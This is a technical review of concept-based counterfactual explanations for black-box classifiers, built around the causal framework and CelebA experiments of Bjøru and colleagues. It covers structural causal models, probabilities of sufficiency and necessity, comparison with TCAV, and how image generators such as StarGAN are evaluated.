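# Counterfactual Explanation of Machine-Learning Models through Causal Interventions on Concepts

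## What does it mean to explain a prediction by changing a concept?

A concept-based counterfactual explanation states what a machine-learning model would have predicted if some property that people can name had been different, for instance if the person in a photograph had been older or a job applicant had had more work experience. The model is a black box, so the explainer feeds it inputs and reads its outputs but does not look inside. The aim comes from explainable AI, which seeks accounts of a model's behaviour that people can understand and that are faithful, meaning accurate about what the model does. The methods come from causal inference, because changing one of a person's circumstances usually changes others, and the explainer has to work out which ones.

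CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, has yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling, wearing glasses and being young. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on it to classify faces as young or old. If this classifier labels a woman young, we can ask whether it would still do so if she were old. The answer depends on what else we think would have been different. Her hair might have gone grey, she might have worn glasses and her skin would have changed, while the backdrop would presumably have been the same.

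### What heatmaps and contrastive examples answer instead

Pixel attribution, a common way to explain an image classifier, scores each region of the image by its contribution to the output and displays the scores as a heatmap. Bjøru and colleagues ran one such method, Grad-CAM, on two faces that their classifier had labelled young. The man's heatmap centred on his chin and the woman's on the area around her eyes. A bright patch on the chin does not show whether the stubble, the jawline or the skin mattered, or whether an older-looking chin would have changed the label.

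Researchers disagree about how useful such maps are. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, considers attribution appropriate for asking why a model gave a particular output for a particular input, but inadequate for finding out the result of an action. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is more critical, arguing that attributions based on association can at best suggest hypotheses. On either view, the maps don't answer the question about the woman's age, because a heatmap describes the photograph as it is and cannot represent her as older.

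A contrastive example comes closer. It is an input similar to the original for which the model gives a different prediction. Most of the literature calls it a "counterfactual explanation", although no causal model is involved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its best-known form with a loan applicant whom a bank refused at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. To find such a statement, they search for the input x′ that minimises

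λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ the desired output, d a measure of distance from the original input x, and λ a weight that the search raises until the output is close enough to y′. Their definition holds all other variables constant and requires no knowledge of causes in the world. That is a real advantage. The statement concerns the model alone, so it can be true however incomes and savings are related outside the bank.

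Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can also mislead the applicant. Beckers uses an example in which a bank grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and a person's savings equal three tenths of their income plus an initial deposit. Someone who earns 50,000 and started with a deposit of 15,000 has savings of 30,000 and a total of 200,000, so the bank refuses. If their savings stayed the same, they would need an income above 75,000. But a higher income would have raised their savings too, so anything above 60,000 is enough.

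The nearest counterfactual also depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades. For one student with a below-average prediction, they searched for the nearest input that would raise the prediction to the average. The student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4, far outside the normal range, and an exam score of 20.6. After they rescaled each variable by its spread in the data, it returned a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

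Searching over an image's raw pixels tends to produce changes that people can barely see. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, get visible changes by passing each candidate through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. But their contrastive images for a CelebA age classifier altered about three facial attributes each on average, so it is unclear which change flipped the label and whether ageing would have produced any of them. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) gives the usual objective for images, which adds the classifier's score to a weighted perceptual distance from the original photograph. Neither term measures the person's actual age. An experiment in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019) even held the age attribute fixed and varied twelve others until the classifier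 rated a face as older. It found that hair mattered most, which is useful to know but shows only what makes a person of a given age look old to the classifier.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, object that visual methods of this kind ignore causal relations and so make unintended changes. They penalise changes to factors that merely correlate with the label. But a classifier may rely on those factors, as they acknowledge, and an explanation that keeps them fixed will tend to hide that reliance.

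Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, explain the difference with an IF-THEN statement. Someone looking for a contrastive example starts from the outcome they want and searches for the IF, while causal inference starts from a given IF and seeks the THEN. One input with a changed prediction is enough to establish a contrastive explanation, but a counterfactual conditional, on the standard philosophical account, must hold in all the closest worlds where its IF part is true, as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out. That paper still measures closeness by the number of input features that differ, so its closest worlds carry no information about causes. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) also calls the standard definition of a counterfactual explanation non-causal and treats work with causal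 models as a separate branch. From here on, "contrastive example" means the result of a search for a changed prediction, and "counterfactual" has its causal sense.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first is about what an observation reveals, the second about what an action would do, and the third about what would have happened in a case that has already turned out another way. The table illustrates these levels with a heating example adapted from *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) and with the same three questions about grey hair and the age classifier.

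| Kind of question | Heating and warmth | Grey hair and the label |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | When the heating is on, how likely is the flat to be warm? | Among people with grey hair, what share does the classifier label old? |
| Intervention | If someone turns the heating on, how likely is the flat to become warm? | If everyone had grey hair, what share would the classifier label old? |
| Counterfactual | The heating was on and the flat was warm. Would it have been warm with the heating off? | This person has brown hair and the label was "young". Would it have been "old" with grey hair? |

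Pearl writes these as P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(y_x | x′, y′). The last is the probability that y would have occurred if x had occurred, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

The answers can differ even with perfect data. People with grey hair tend to have wrinkles too, so a classifier that responds only to wrinkles would label most of them old, but dyeing everyone's hair grey would change none of its labels. Beckers gives a starker example, in which everybody with very large savings rents a safety deposit box and every box-holder qualifies for a loan, but renting a box does not help anyone get one. An experiment would show that grey hair and box rental do not affect these decisions, but it would not answer the counterfactual question. As Pearl notes, researchers cannot go back to the patients who took a drug in a trial and see how they would have fared without it.

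A researcher needs a structural causal model (SCM) to answer questions at all three levels. An SCM consists of a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects; a structural function for each variable, which sets its value from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are unobserved causes outside the model. In a small SCM with an arrow from age to grey hair, the structural function for hair takes the person's age and one exogenous variable, u, which stands for everything else that affects greying, such as genes or hair dye. The person goes grey when old for some values of u and never does for others.

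An intervention, written do(...), replaces a variable's structural function with a fixed value and leaves every other function as it was. Under do(grey hair), the hair is grey but the person's age does not change, because the arrow runs from age to hair. Under do(old), the function for hair still operates, so the hair may turn grey. A counterfactual combines such an intervention with what is known about the case. The photograph of a young woman with brown hair is evidence about her u, and whatever it shows about u must also hold in the imagined world in which she is old. The photograph does not show whether she is someone who will go grey, so the answer is a probability.

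### The black-box model, the generator and the causal model

To connect an SCM to a classifier, Bjøru and colleagues use three components. The black-box model h takes an input x, here the pixels, and returns a prediction ŷ = h(x). The causal model M is an SCM over the concepts z. A concept is a property of the input that people can name, such as "grey hair", and the concept vocabulary is the set of concepts in which explanations may be stated. The third component is the generator α, which produces an input from concept values:

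x = α(z, w)

The residual factors w are everything in the input that the vocabulary does not describe, such as the background of a photograph. When the explanation is for a single image, w keeps the value it had in that image.

Influence runs from the exogenous variables to the concepts, from the concepts and residual factors to the pixels, and from the pixels to the prediction. Bjøru and colleagues intervene only on the concepts, because setting pixels directly would not express the explanation in terms of concepts, and an intervention on u or w would mean nothing to the person reading it.

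Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) had already drawn much the same graph for images in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They noted that the step from image to output is known exactly, since anyone with access to the classifier can run it on any image, while the step from the world to the image is known far less well. Counterfactuals about a classifier are therefore easier in one respect than counterfactuals about patients, because given the photograph that would have existed, we can compute the classifier's output. The hard part is finding out what that photograph would have looked like, and M and α are used for this.

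"Young" can mean either the person's true attribute, which helps cause the image, or the classifier's prediction, which the image causes. Goyal and colleagues illustrate the first direction with an example from earlier work on handwritten digits, in which a writer intends a 7 and that intention guides the hand to produce an image of a 7. Treating the pixels as a cause of the person's age would reverse that direction. So do(old) changes the woman's age, and the classifier responds to the resulting image. If it still predicts "young", the explanation has uncovered an error.

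### The average and the individual concept effect

A concept effect is the change in a model's output that results from changing a concept. Goyal and colleagues define its average over a population, for a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), as

average effect = E[h(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[h(x) | do(C = 0)]

where E is the mean over the inputs that would arise under each intervention. They illustrate it with images of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough data the network nevertheless gave the same output whichever colour a bar had, so the average effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a method that looks for a concept's direction in a network's internal activations and measures how often a step that way raises the score of a class, gave colour the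 maximum importance of 1.0. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) draws the same contrast, with TCAV on the side of association.

Goyal and colleagues assume that an intervention changes one concept and leaves the others alone. In the model of Bjøru and colleagues, do(old) also affects hair and glasses through the arrows of the graph. The same formula can therefore give different numbers for the same classifier, depending on M.

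For a single case, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define an individual effect. In the notation used so far it is

individual effect = E[h(x′) | x] − h(x)

where x is the observed input and x′ the input that would have existed had the concept taken its new value. Abraham and colleagues hold fixed the whole situation that gave rise to the input. Since nobody observes that situation directly, the formula averages over the situations that fit x.

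In a toy example based on restaurant reviews, a diner praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter, and human raters give the review an overall rating of four out of five. When the review is changed to say the lobster was terrible, they rate it two. This two-point drop is the effect of the change on human raters. The individual concept effect compares a classifier's outputs on the two texts, which might differ by more or not at all.

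Averaging individual effects over many such pairs estimates the average effect. This average can be zero even when individual effects are large, because a change may raise the output in some cases and lower it in others. It is therefore a poor guide to any one person's prediction. When the output is a label, Bjøru and colleagues report the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that changing the concept would have changed the label, given that neither the concept's new value nor the new label actually occurred.

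### The assumptions

These quantities describe the black-box model correctly only under certain conditions, most of which Bjøru and colleagues state for their own framework.

- The black-box model always returns the same output for the same input.
- The vocabulary includes the concepts whose change would move an input across the model's decision boundary.
- It is possible to set the chosen concept without directly setting any other.
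- The residual factors are independent of the concepts and stay as they were when a concept changes.
- The generator alters everything in the input that the new concept values call for, and nothing else.
- The causal graph matches the way the concepts influence one another in the world.
- Each exogenous variable feeds into one concept only and is independent of the rest, so that no two concepts share a hidden cause.
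- The structural functions, and the distribution over the exogenous variables, are those of the real process.

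## How is a concept counterfactual calculated?

If all of those conditions hold, Pearl's method answers a counterfactual question in three steps. In the first, abduction, the researcher works out which values of the exogenous variables fit the case and how probable each of them is. In the second, action, the researcher replaces the structural function of the chosen concept with the concept's new value. In the third, prediction, the researcher runs the altered model with the exogenous values from the first step.

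Abduction distinguishes a counterfactual from a forecast. If a gambler bet on an even number and rolled a three, she would certainly have won by betting on odd, because her bet does not affect the die. A forecast for a new roll would put her chance of winning at one half.

### Would this person have gone grey?

Bjøru and colleagues give the full structural function for grey hair, so their numbers can illustrate the calculation. In their causal graph, grey hair depends on gender and age. CelebA records both as yes-or-no labels, which makes four kinds of person and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for which of the four have grey hair. The exogenous variable u picks the rule that applies to a given person. They kept five of the rules and gave the other eleven zero probability, including those under which someone is grey when young but not when old.

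| Rule picked by u | Probability | Fits a young man without grey hair? | Fits a young woman without grey hair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never grey | 0.774 | Yes | Yes |
| Grey if male and old | 0.151 | Yes | Yes |
| Grey if old | 0.071 | Yes | Yes |
| Grey if male or old | 0.003 | No | Yes |
| Always grey | 0.001 | No | No |

The four groups' shares of grey-haired people in CelebA, together with the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, determine a unique probability for each of the five rules. A different choice of rules could have fitted the same shares, so a graph and data alone usually allow a range of answers.

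Take a young man whose hair is not grey. Three rules fit him, with a total probability of 0.996. Under do(old), the first of them leaves his hair as it is and the other two turn it grey, so

P(grey if old | young man, not grey) = (0.151 + 0.071) / 0.996 = 0.222 / 0.996 ≈ 0.22

Four rules fit a young woman without grey hair, and under two of them she would have grey hair in old age. The probability that she would is (0.071 + 0.003) / 0.999, or about 0.07.

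Abduction hardly matters in these two cases. If we ignored the man's present hair and asked how many men would be grey if they were old, the interventional answer from the table would be 0.226, almost the same number. Brown hair is expected in a young man, so observing it rules out very little. The counterfactual and interventional answers differ most for unusual people, such as a young man who is already grey. Only the last two rules fit him, and under both he would be grey when old, so his probability is 1, while the figure for men in general is still 0.226.

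The figures are low because CelebA contains few grey-haired celebrities, so about three quarters of people in the model never go grey. Bjøru and colleagues point out that someone who wanted explanations closer to common experience could change the probabilities by hand. That would change the explanations even though the classifier stayed the same.

### From hair to label

To get from concepts to a label, Bjøru and colleagues divide the concepts into three groups. One is the concept to be changed, c. Another consists of its descendants d, which are all the concepts that c affects, directly or through others. The rest, r, are out of the intervention's reach. For an image x with label ŷ, the probability that the label would have been ŷ′ if c had been c′ is

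P(ŷ′ if c′ | x) = Σ P(d′ if c′ | c, d, r) × 1[h(α(c′, d′, r, w)) = ŷ′]

where the sum runs over every combination of values d′ that the descendants could take. The first factor is the probability of that combination, calculated by the three steps as for grey hair. The second is 1 if the classifier h returns ŷ′ for the image that the generator α makes from those concepts and the residual factors w, and 0 if it returns anything else.

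All the uncertainty is in the first factor. The second comes from running the classifier on a generated image, and two yes-or-no descendants require only four such images. The formula also assumes that the generator can be run backwards, so that an image determines its concepts and residual factors. The label ŷ then adds no evidence, because the classifier always gives the same output for the same image.

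In one example from the experiment, the classifier had correctly labelled a woman young. The intervention was do(old), whose descendants are grey hair and glasses. The generator made four older versions of her, and the classifier labelled three of them old. It still labelled the version with neither grey hair nor glasses young. The probability that the classifier would have labelled her old is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair, glasses or both, which came to 0.121. If she had been old, the classifier would most likely have got her age wrong.

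Bjøru and colleagues also calculated the interventional version and got 0.137. This version draws hair and glasses afresh for a woman like her and ignores what she actually looks like. Grey hair can explain very little of the gap between this and the counterfactual value, since a woman's chance of grey hair in old age is 0.075 before abduction and 0.074 after it. Most of the gap must come from glasses. The photograph shows that she does not wear them now, which rules out her being someone who would wear them at any age.

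Each explanation has the form "the label would have been ŷ′ with probability p if the concept had been c′". Bjøru and colleagues took this form from *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021), which introduced LEWIS, a system for explaining decisions such as loan approvals. They suggest that p should generally be high for an explanation to be useful, and that p could be left out when it is above some threshold. This seems right for someone who wants to know what would change the label. But for someone auditing the classifier, the 0.121 is one of the paper's more interesting results, because it exposes a likely mistake.

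### Which questions need a full causal model?

The question about this woman is local because it concerns a single image. Answering it requires a full SCM, since abduction is impossible without one, unless the changed concept has no descendants. In that case, the sum has a single term and the answer is 0 or 1. Grey hair has no descendants in the age model, so determining whether it would have flipped a label requires the generator and the classifier but not the probabilities in the table.

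A subgroup question concerns people who share some concept values and a prediction, such as everyone without grey hair whom the classifier labelled young. Bjøru and colleagues answer it by averaging the local probabilities over all the test images that fit the description, so answering it requires everything needed to answer the local questions.

A global question, such as "What share of people would the classifier label old if everyone were old?", sets no conditions. It is interventional, so a causal Bayesian network is enough to answer it. Such a network has the same graph as an SCM but stores only the probability of each concept given its direct causes, with no functions or exogenous variables.

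When a group is defined by its concepts alone, without regard to the prediction, a question about it is interventional unless the intervention can affect those concepts. Making women old does not change their gender, so a question about women under do(old) is interventional. Making people without grey hair old may give some of them grey hair, so a question about this group is counterfactual, because it refers both to the hair they have and to the hair they would have had.

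### What the age classifier responds to

Besides the age classifier, Bjøru and colleagues trained one to label faces as attractive or not. Both were 50-layer ResNets, a standard type of image network, and both were more than 80% accurate. For each, the researchers chose a vocabulary from CelebA's 40 labels by picking those that correlated most with the target. They used a program for learning causal graphs to find which concepts depended on one another, and a large language model, as the expert, to set the direction of the arrows. They sometimes overruled the data. For example, age and gender are correlated in CelebA, but they took this to be an accident of which celebrities were included and forced the two to be independent.

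They built the structural functions by hand, like the grey-hair table. For the generator they used StarGAN, a network that alters a photograph to match a list of concept values. They used the original photograph in place of the residual factors.

The probability of sufficiency for changing the classification from "young" to "old" was 0.318 for adding grey hair, 0.002 for adding glasses, 0.000 for removing makeup and 0.972 for changing age itself. Making a young face old would therefore nearly always change the classifier's output, as it should, but the 0.972 does not show which visual changes are responsible. Grey hair and glasses are only part of what changes, since StarGAN also adds wrinkles and bags under the eyes when it makes a face old.

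The grey-hair score covers 1,505 test images of people without grey hair whom the classifier had labelled young. Each image contributes either 0 or 1, so a score of 0.318 means that about 479 of them changed label. The effect was much stronger for men (0.580 across 519 images) than for women (0.181 across 986). It also looked stronger among people wearing glasses (0.814 for men and 0.400 for women), but those groups contained only 43 men and 15 women.

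Bjøru and colleagues suggest that a result like this could prompt a check for bias before anyone uses the classifier. I would look at the generated images first, because they report that the grey-haired faces were of comparatively poor quality, which may have contributed to some of the changed labels.

Glasses appear irrelevant with a score of 0.002, yet for the woman in the earlier example, adding glasses to her older face was enough to change the label. The score measures the effect of glasses on people as they otherwise are, most of whom look young. A concept that matters only in combination with another will score close to zero by itself. The formula allows several concepts to change at once, but n yes-or-no concepts have 2ⁿ subsets, and Bjøru and colleagues leave the search for the best combination to later work.

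### Why did TCAV rank arched eyebrows first?

Bjøru and colleagues compared their scores for the attractiveness classifier with those of TCAV, which relies on concept directions. They asked what would change the label for young people whom the classifier had labelled "not attractive". Some of their results follow.

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
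| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.660 | 0.646 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |

By TCAV, arched eyebrows are the best thing anyone could acquire. By the probability of sufficiency they are nearly useless.

The two methods' results differ partly because they count different things. TCAV counts the images for which a tiny step in the concept's direction raises the score for "attractive" by any amount, while the probability of sufficiency counts the images whose label changes. If arched eyebrows raised every score very slightly, TCAV would be close to 1 and the probability of sufficiency close to 0, and both would be correct.

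But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the methods also differ on the sign of the effect. Removing arched eyebrows changed the label to "attractive" for 21% of the men who had them, whereas TCAV implies that removal should almost never make that label more likely. Bjøru and colleagues think correlated concepts may be the cause. TCAV learns its direction from photographs of people with and without arched eyebrows, who will also differ in other ways, whereas the generator is supposed to change only the eyebrows.

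There is good evidence that concept directions get mixed up in this way. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) computed directions for CelebA's labels in networks trained to recognise blond hair. Labels that often occur together, such as smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, had very similar directions, while labels that rarely do, such as moustache and makeup, had opposite ones. A step towards one concept is therefore partly a step towards or away from several others.

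Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested whether this produces false alarms. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images in which the outline of a microscope lens never appeared, so it could not have learned to rely on that artefact. They then tested it on new images where the lens appeared mostly alongside melanoma. The lens still came out as important on two scores based on concept directions. In a second test, with a timestamp that was also absent from all training data, one of these scores ranged from 0.5% to 11% of the total importance, depending on how often the timestamp appeared with the lens.

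Neither study examined arched eyebrows in the attractiveness classifier, so the explanation for that disagreement is a reasonable guess. Alternatively, StarGAN may have changed more than the eyebrows. Nobody has ruled this out, since Bjøru and colleagues checked the generated images only by eye.

### Sufficient, necessary, or neither

All the scores so far are about sufficiency, so they start from people who lack both the new concept value and the new label. The probability of necessity starts from people who have both and asks whether they would have lost the label without the concept. For grey hair and the label "old",

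sufficiency = P("old" if grey | not grey, "young")

necessity = P("young" if not grey | grey, "old")

If a classifier outputs "old" whenever a face has grey hair or wrinkles, grey hair is always sufficient for that label, but it is necessary only for grey-haired people without wrinkles, because those with wrinkles would keep the label anyway. If the classifier required both grey hair and wrinkles, grey hair would always be necessary but would be sufficient only for people with wrinkles. The 0.318 from CelebA therefore doesn't show how many grey-haired people would lose the label "old" if their hair were not grey.

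For a yes-or-no concept, the probability that grey hair would have changed "young" to "old" is also the probability that not having grey hair was necessary for "young". This equivalence doesn't necessarily hold for concepts with three or more possible values. For example, if changing a person's hair from brown to grey would flip the label but changing it to blond would not, grey hair is sufficient for the change, but brown hair was not necessary for the original label.

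LEWIS reports the probabilities of both sufficiency and necessity and uses them for different people. An applicant rejected for a loan wants to know what would be sufficient for approval, while someone who got the loan may want to know which of their circumstances were necessary. Bjøru and colleagues assume no preferred outcome and calculate only the probability of sufficiency.

Both probabilities depend on the structural functions, even when cause and effect have no hidden common cause, as Tian and Pearl (2013) note in *Probabilities of Causation*. They also show that the two probabilities can be calculated from data under extra assumptions, such as monotonicity. For grey hair, monotonicity would mean that nobody would be grey if young but not if old. Bjøru and colleagues also assumed this when they discarded rules from their table.

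To calculate a probability of sufficiency, one sets the chosen concept and lets everything else respond as it normally would. Beckers calls this weak sufficiency and warns that it may not guarantee the outcome in practice. In his example, a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient because they normally lead to savings of 40,000, for a total of 250,000. But if the applicant hears that their income and deposit suffice, decides they don't need such high savings, and spends 20,000, the total falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses.

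Direct sufficiency, the strictest version, requires the outcome to follow whatever happens to the other variables. By that standard, savings of 45,001 suffice but the applicant's income and deposit do not. Beckers prefers an intermediate version, in which the explanation also lists the variables that people must not interfere with for it to hold. Such a list would also help in the case of the woman whom the classifier would have labelled old with probability 0.121. That probability holds only if her hair and glasses are free to change with age. If she dyed her hair and refused to wear glasses, it would be zero.

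### Does it matter which cause was at work?

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, object that these probabilities ignore how the outcome came about. Their example is the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without checking. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her because it was bad. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her. Neither change alone would have got her the loan, so every score based on changing one thing at a time is zero. Yet it seems obvious that the bank rejected her because she is a woman.

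The theory of actual causality, which comes from philosophy and computer science, gets this right by holding some facts fixed while changing others. Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If that fact is held fixed and Alice is changed to a man, the bank grants the loan. No choice of facts to hold fixed would make her credit the cause. Beckers argued in 2022 that an explanation should name actual causes in roughly this sense.

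Urbaniak and colleagues also give a probabilistic version to show that the usual probabilities can rank the causes wrongly. The bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects anyone it does not check. A man who fails the check still gets the loan 5% of the time, and a woman who passes is refused 10% of the time. They calculate the probability of necessity and sufficiency, the probability that the outcome would occur with a factor's actual value but not with its other value. This is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for Alice's gender and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for her credit. The measure therefore makes her credit four times as important as her gender, even though the bank never looked at her credit.

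Their own measure averages over many combinations of factors to change and facts to hold fixed. When the facts it can hold fixed include "did not fail a check", gender scores 0.263 and credit 0.199. When they don't, credit again scores higher, at 0.240 compared with 0.210 for gender.

I think the example with chance is weaker than it looks. Abduction is supposed to use everything known about the case, but the figures of 0.045 and 0.18 leave out the fact that the bank didn't check Alice. If we include it, her credit scores exactly 0, since better credit makes no difference to someone the bank doesn't check. Under the bank's model, seven in eight unchecked women would have been checked if they were men, and 5% of those would have got the loan despite failing the check, so gender scores about 0.044. Gender now scores higher than credit without holding any facts fixed. The formula of Bjøru and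 colleagues conditions on all the concepts of the case, so it would also avoid the mistake if the vocabulary had a concept for whether a check took place.

The version without chance is harder to answer. No amount of extra evidence about Alice will raise either score above zero, and changing gender and credit together only shows that the two jointly mattered. I think the example shows that "Would she have got the loan if she had been a man?" and "Did the bank reject her because she is a woman?" are different questions. The answer to the first is no, which someone advising Alice's brother, whose credit is just as bad, would need to know. Someone investigating the bank for discrimination needs the answer to the second, which a probability of sufficiency does not provide.

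## How is the changed input produced?

The bank that rejected Alice uses a few recorded facts, so we can test a different gender by changing one entry and recalculating whatever depends on it. Models that classify photographs or score text need a new photograph or text. Researchers generate an image, have a language model rewrite the text, or look for a real example that already has the new concept value. Some don't produce a new input, and instead train another model to predict how the black box would have responded. All of these methods have to change the concept while keeping the rest of the case the same, and those that do one well often do the other badly.

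### Generating a new image

Goyal and colleagues used a conditional autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder learns to compress an image, along with its class and concept labels, into a short code, and the decoder learns to rebuild the image from the code and both labels. The code stands in for the residual factors, so decoding it with a different concept label should change only the concept in the image.

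To estimate an average effect, they drew codes at random, decoded each one with and without the concept, and averaged the difference in the classifier's output. To estimate the effect for a single image, they encoded it, flipped its concept label, decoded the result, and compared the classifier's outputs on the new and original images. One of their classifiers was trained on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a person in glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman, and when the autoencoder removed the glasses, the probability fell to 0.40.

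On artificial images they could edit the concept directly, so they knew the true average effect. The table gives some of their results for the colour of a bar and for an object pasted onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. The percentages show how much of each class in the classifier's training data had the concept.

| Concept | Shares in the two classes | True effect | Estimate from random codes | Estimate from encoded images |
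|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |

Random codes gave good estimates throughout. Encoded images gave about half the true effect in two rows and almost none in another, although on coloured digits both methods were within 0.005 of the truth. This is a problem for local explanations, which have to start from a particular person's image. Goyal and colleagues do not explain the gap. Possibly the code still contained the old colour, and the decoder used that instead of the new label.

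*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) provides some support for this. It tested a related kind of autoencoder on high-resolution CelebA faces and found that the edits showed the requested attribute less reliably as the model inferred more of the code from the original photograph.

StarGAN, the generator that Bjøru and colleagues used, works directly on the photograph, without a separate latent code. During training, a set of classifiers checks that the output shows the requested values. The network also has to recover the original photograph from its own output and the original values, which discourages needless changes.

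Causal diffusion models follow Pearl's three steps more closely. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) writes the edited image as

x′ = f(f⁻¹(x, z), z′)

where z and z′ are the old and new concept values. The model first runs backwards from the photograph to the noise that would have produced it under the old values, which is abduction. It then runs forwards from the same noise with the new values. The noise acts as w, and a causal model over the concepts has to supply z′, including any grey hair that comes with age.

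More recent systems use general-purpose models for most of this work. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a vision-language model takes an image and its caption, lists concepts such as age and hair colour, and infers how they affect one another. It then chooses three interventions, traces their consequences and writes a prompt for each. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL uses these prompts to produce the edited images. This saves the work of labelling concepts, but the evaluation consisted of looking at a few examples, and Stable Diffusion XL had also generated the original images.

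### How StarGAN can mislead

Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may leave traces of the old concept values in an edited image. They use the whole original photograph as the residual factors, which therefore include features that the edit should replace, such as a young woman's smooth skin. They assume that StarGAN removes all such traces. If it doesn't, the classifier may have good reason to call the "old" face young. In the earlier example, the classifier still labelled an older version of the woman without grey hair or glasses as young. The classifier may have made a mistake, or StarGAN may not have aged her enough.

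Age causes another problem, because CelebA records it only as young or old. StarGAN learned what a typical face in each group looks like and moves every face towards one of them, even when the requested age is unchanged. Suppose a man in glasses is near the dividing line, so that CelebA lists him as young but the classifier labels him old. We ask StarGAN to remove his glasses without changing his age, but it also makes him look several years younger, and the classifier now labels him young. The explanation then attributes the new label to removing the glasses, though the younger face may have caused it. Bjøru and colleagues warn that this is especially harmful when the classifier's original label was wrong, which is when people most want an explanation.

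The grey hair is of poor quality, presumably because few people in CelebA have it, and this can mislead in the same way. If the classifier reacts to smudges around the hairline, the probability of sufficiency will include that reaction as an effect of grey hair.

Bjøru and colleagues checked the pictures only by looking at them, which is unlikely to reveal all of this. They trained the classifier and the generator on the same photographs, so both can learn the same accidental associations. If grey-haired celebrities tend to wear ties, StarGAN may add a collar and tie along with the grey hair, and the classifier may respond to the tie. Bjøru and colleagues assumed that any remaining errors were negligible for the faces they chose.

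### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

Standard tests for image edits come from *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, which derived them from the axioms of counterfactual logic. In the table, F(x, z, z′) is the image a generator produces when it changes the concepts of x from z to z′.

| Test | What the generator has to do | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
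| Composition | Make an edit that changes nothing | x with F(x, z, z) |
| Reversibility | Change a concept and change it back | x with F(F(x, z, z′), z′, z) |
| Effectiveness | Change a concept | z′ with the value that a separate predictor reads from F(x, z, z′) |

A composition test, which applies an "empty" edit that requests no change, would reveal StarGAN's tendency to shift ages. If the empty edit makes a face look younger, comparing an edited image with the original is unreliable. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) repeats the empty edit several times to measure how errors build up. It also scores realism and whether an edit changes more than it needs to.

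None of these scores means much on its own. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator that always returns the original image scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. Real generators can come close to doing this. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, the training setting with the best composition and reversibility also had low effectiveness, because the model had learned to ignore the requested concept values.

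A method's design can guarantee a perfect composition score. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes an editing method that moves an image by the difference between two predictions, one for the old concept values and one for the new. When the values are the same, the predictions are identical and the image does not move. This provably holds however badly the underlying network was trained, so the score does not measure the quality of edits that change something. The method has no such guarantee for reversibility. Composition has no clear meaning for some generators, so *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves it out when testing guided diffusion, which pushes an image harder towards the requested values than ordinary generation does.

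Measured effectiveness depends on the predictor used to check the edited image. Researchers usually train it on the same kind of data as the generator, so it may rely on the same shortcuts. A predictor that had learned to recognise grey hair partly by ties would label the person as grey-haired after an edit that added a tie and barely changed the hair.

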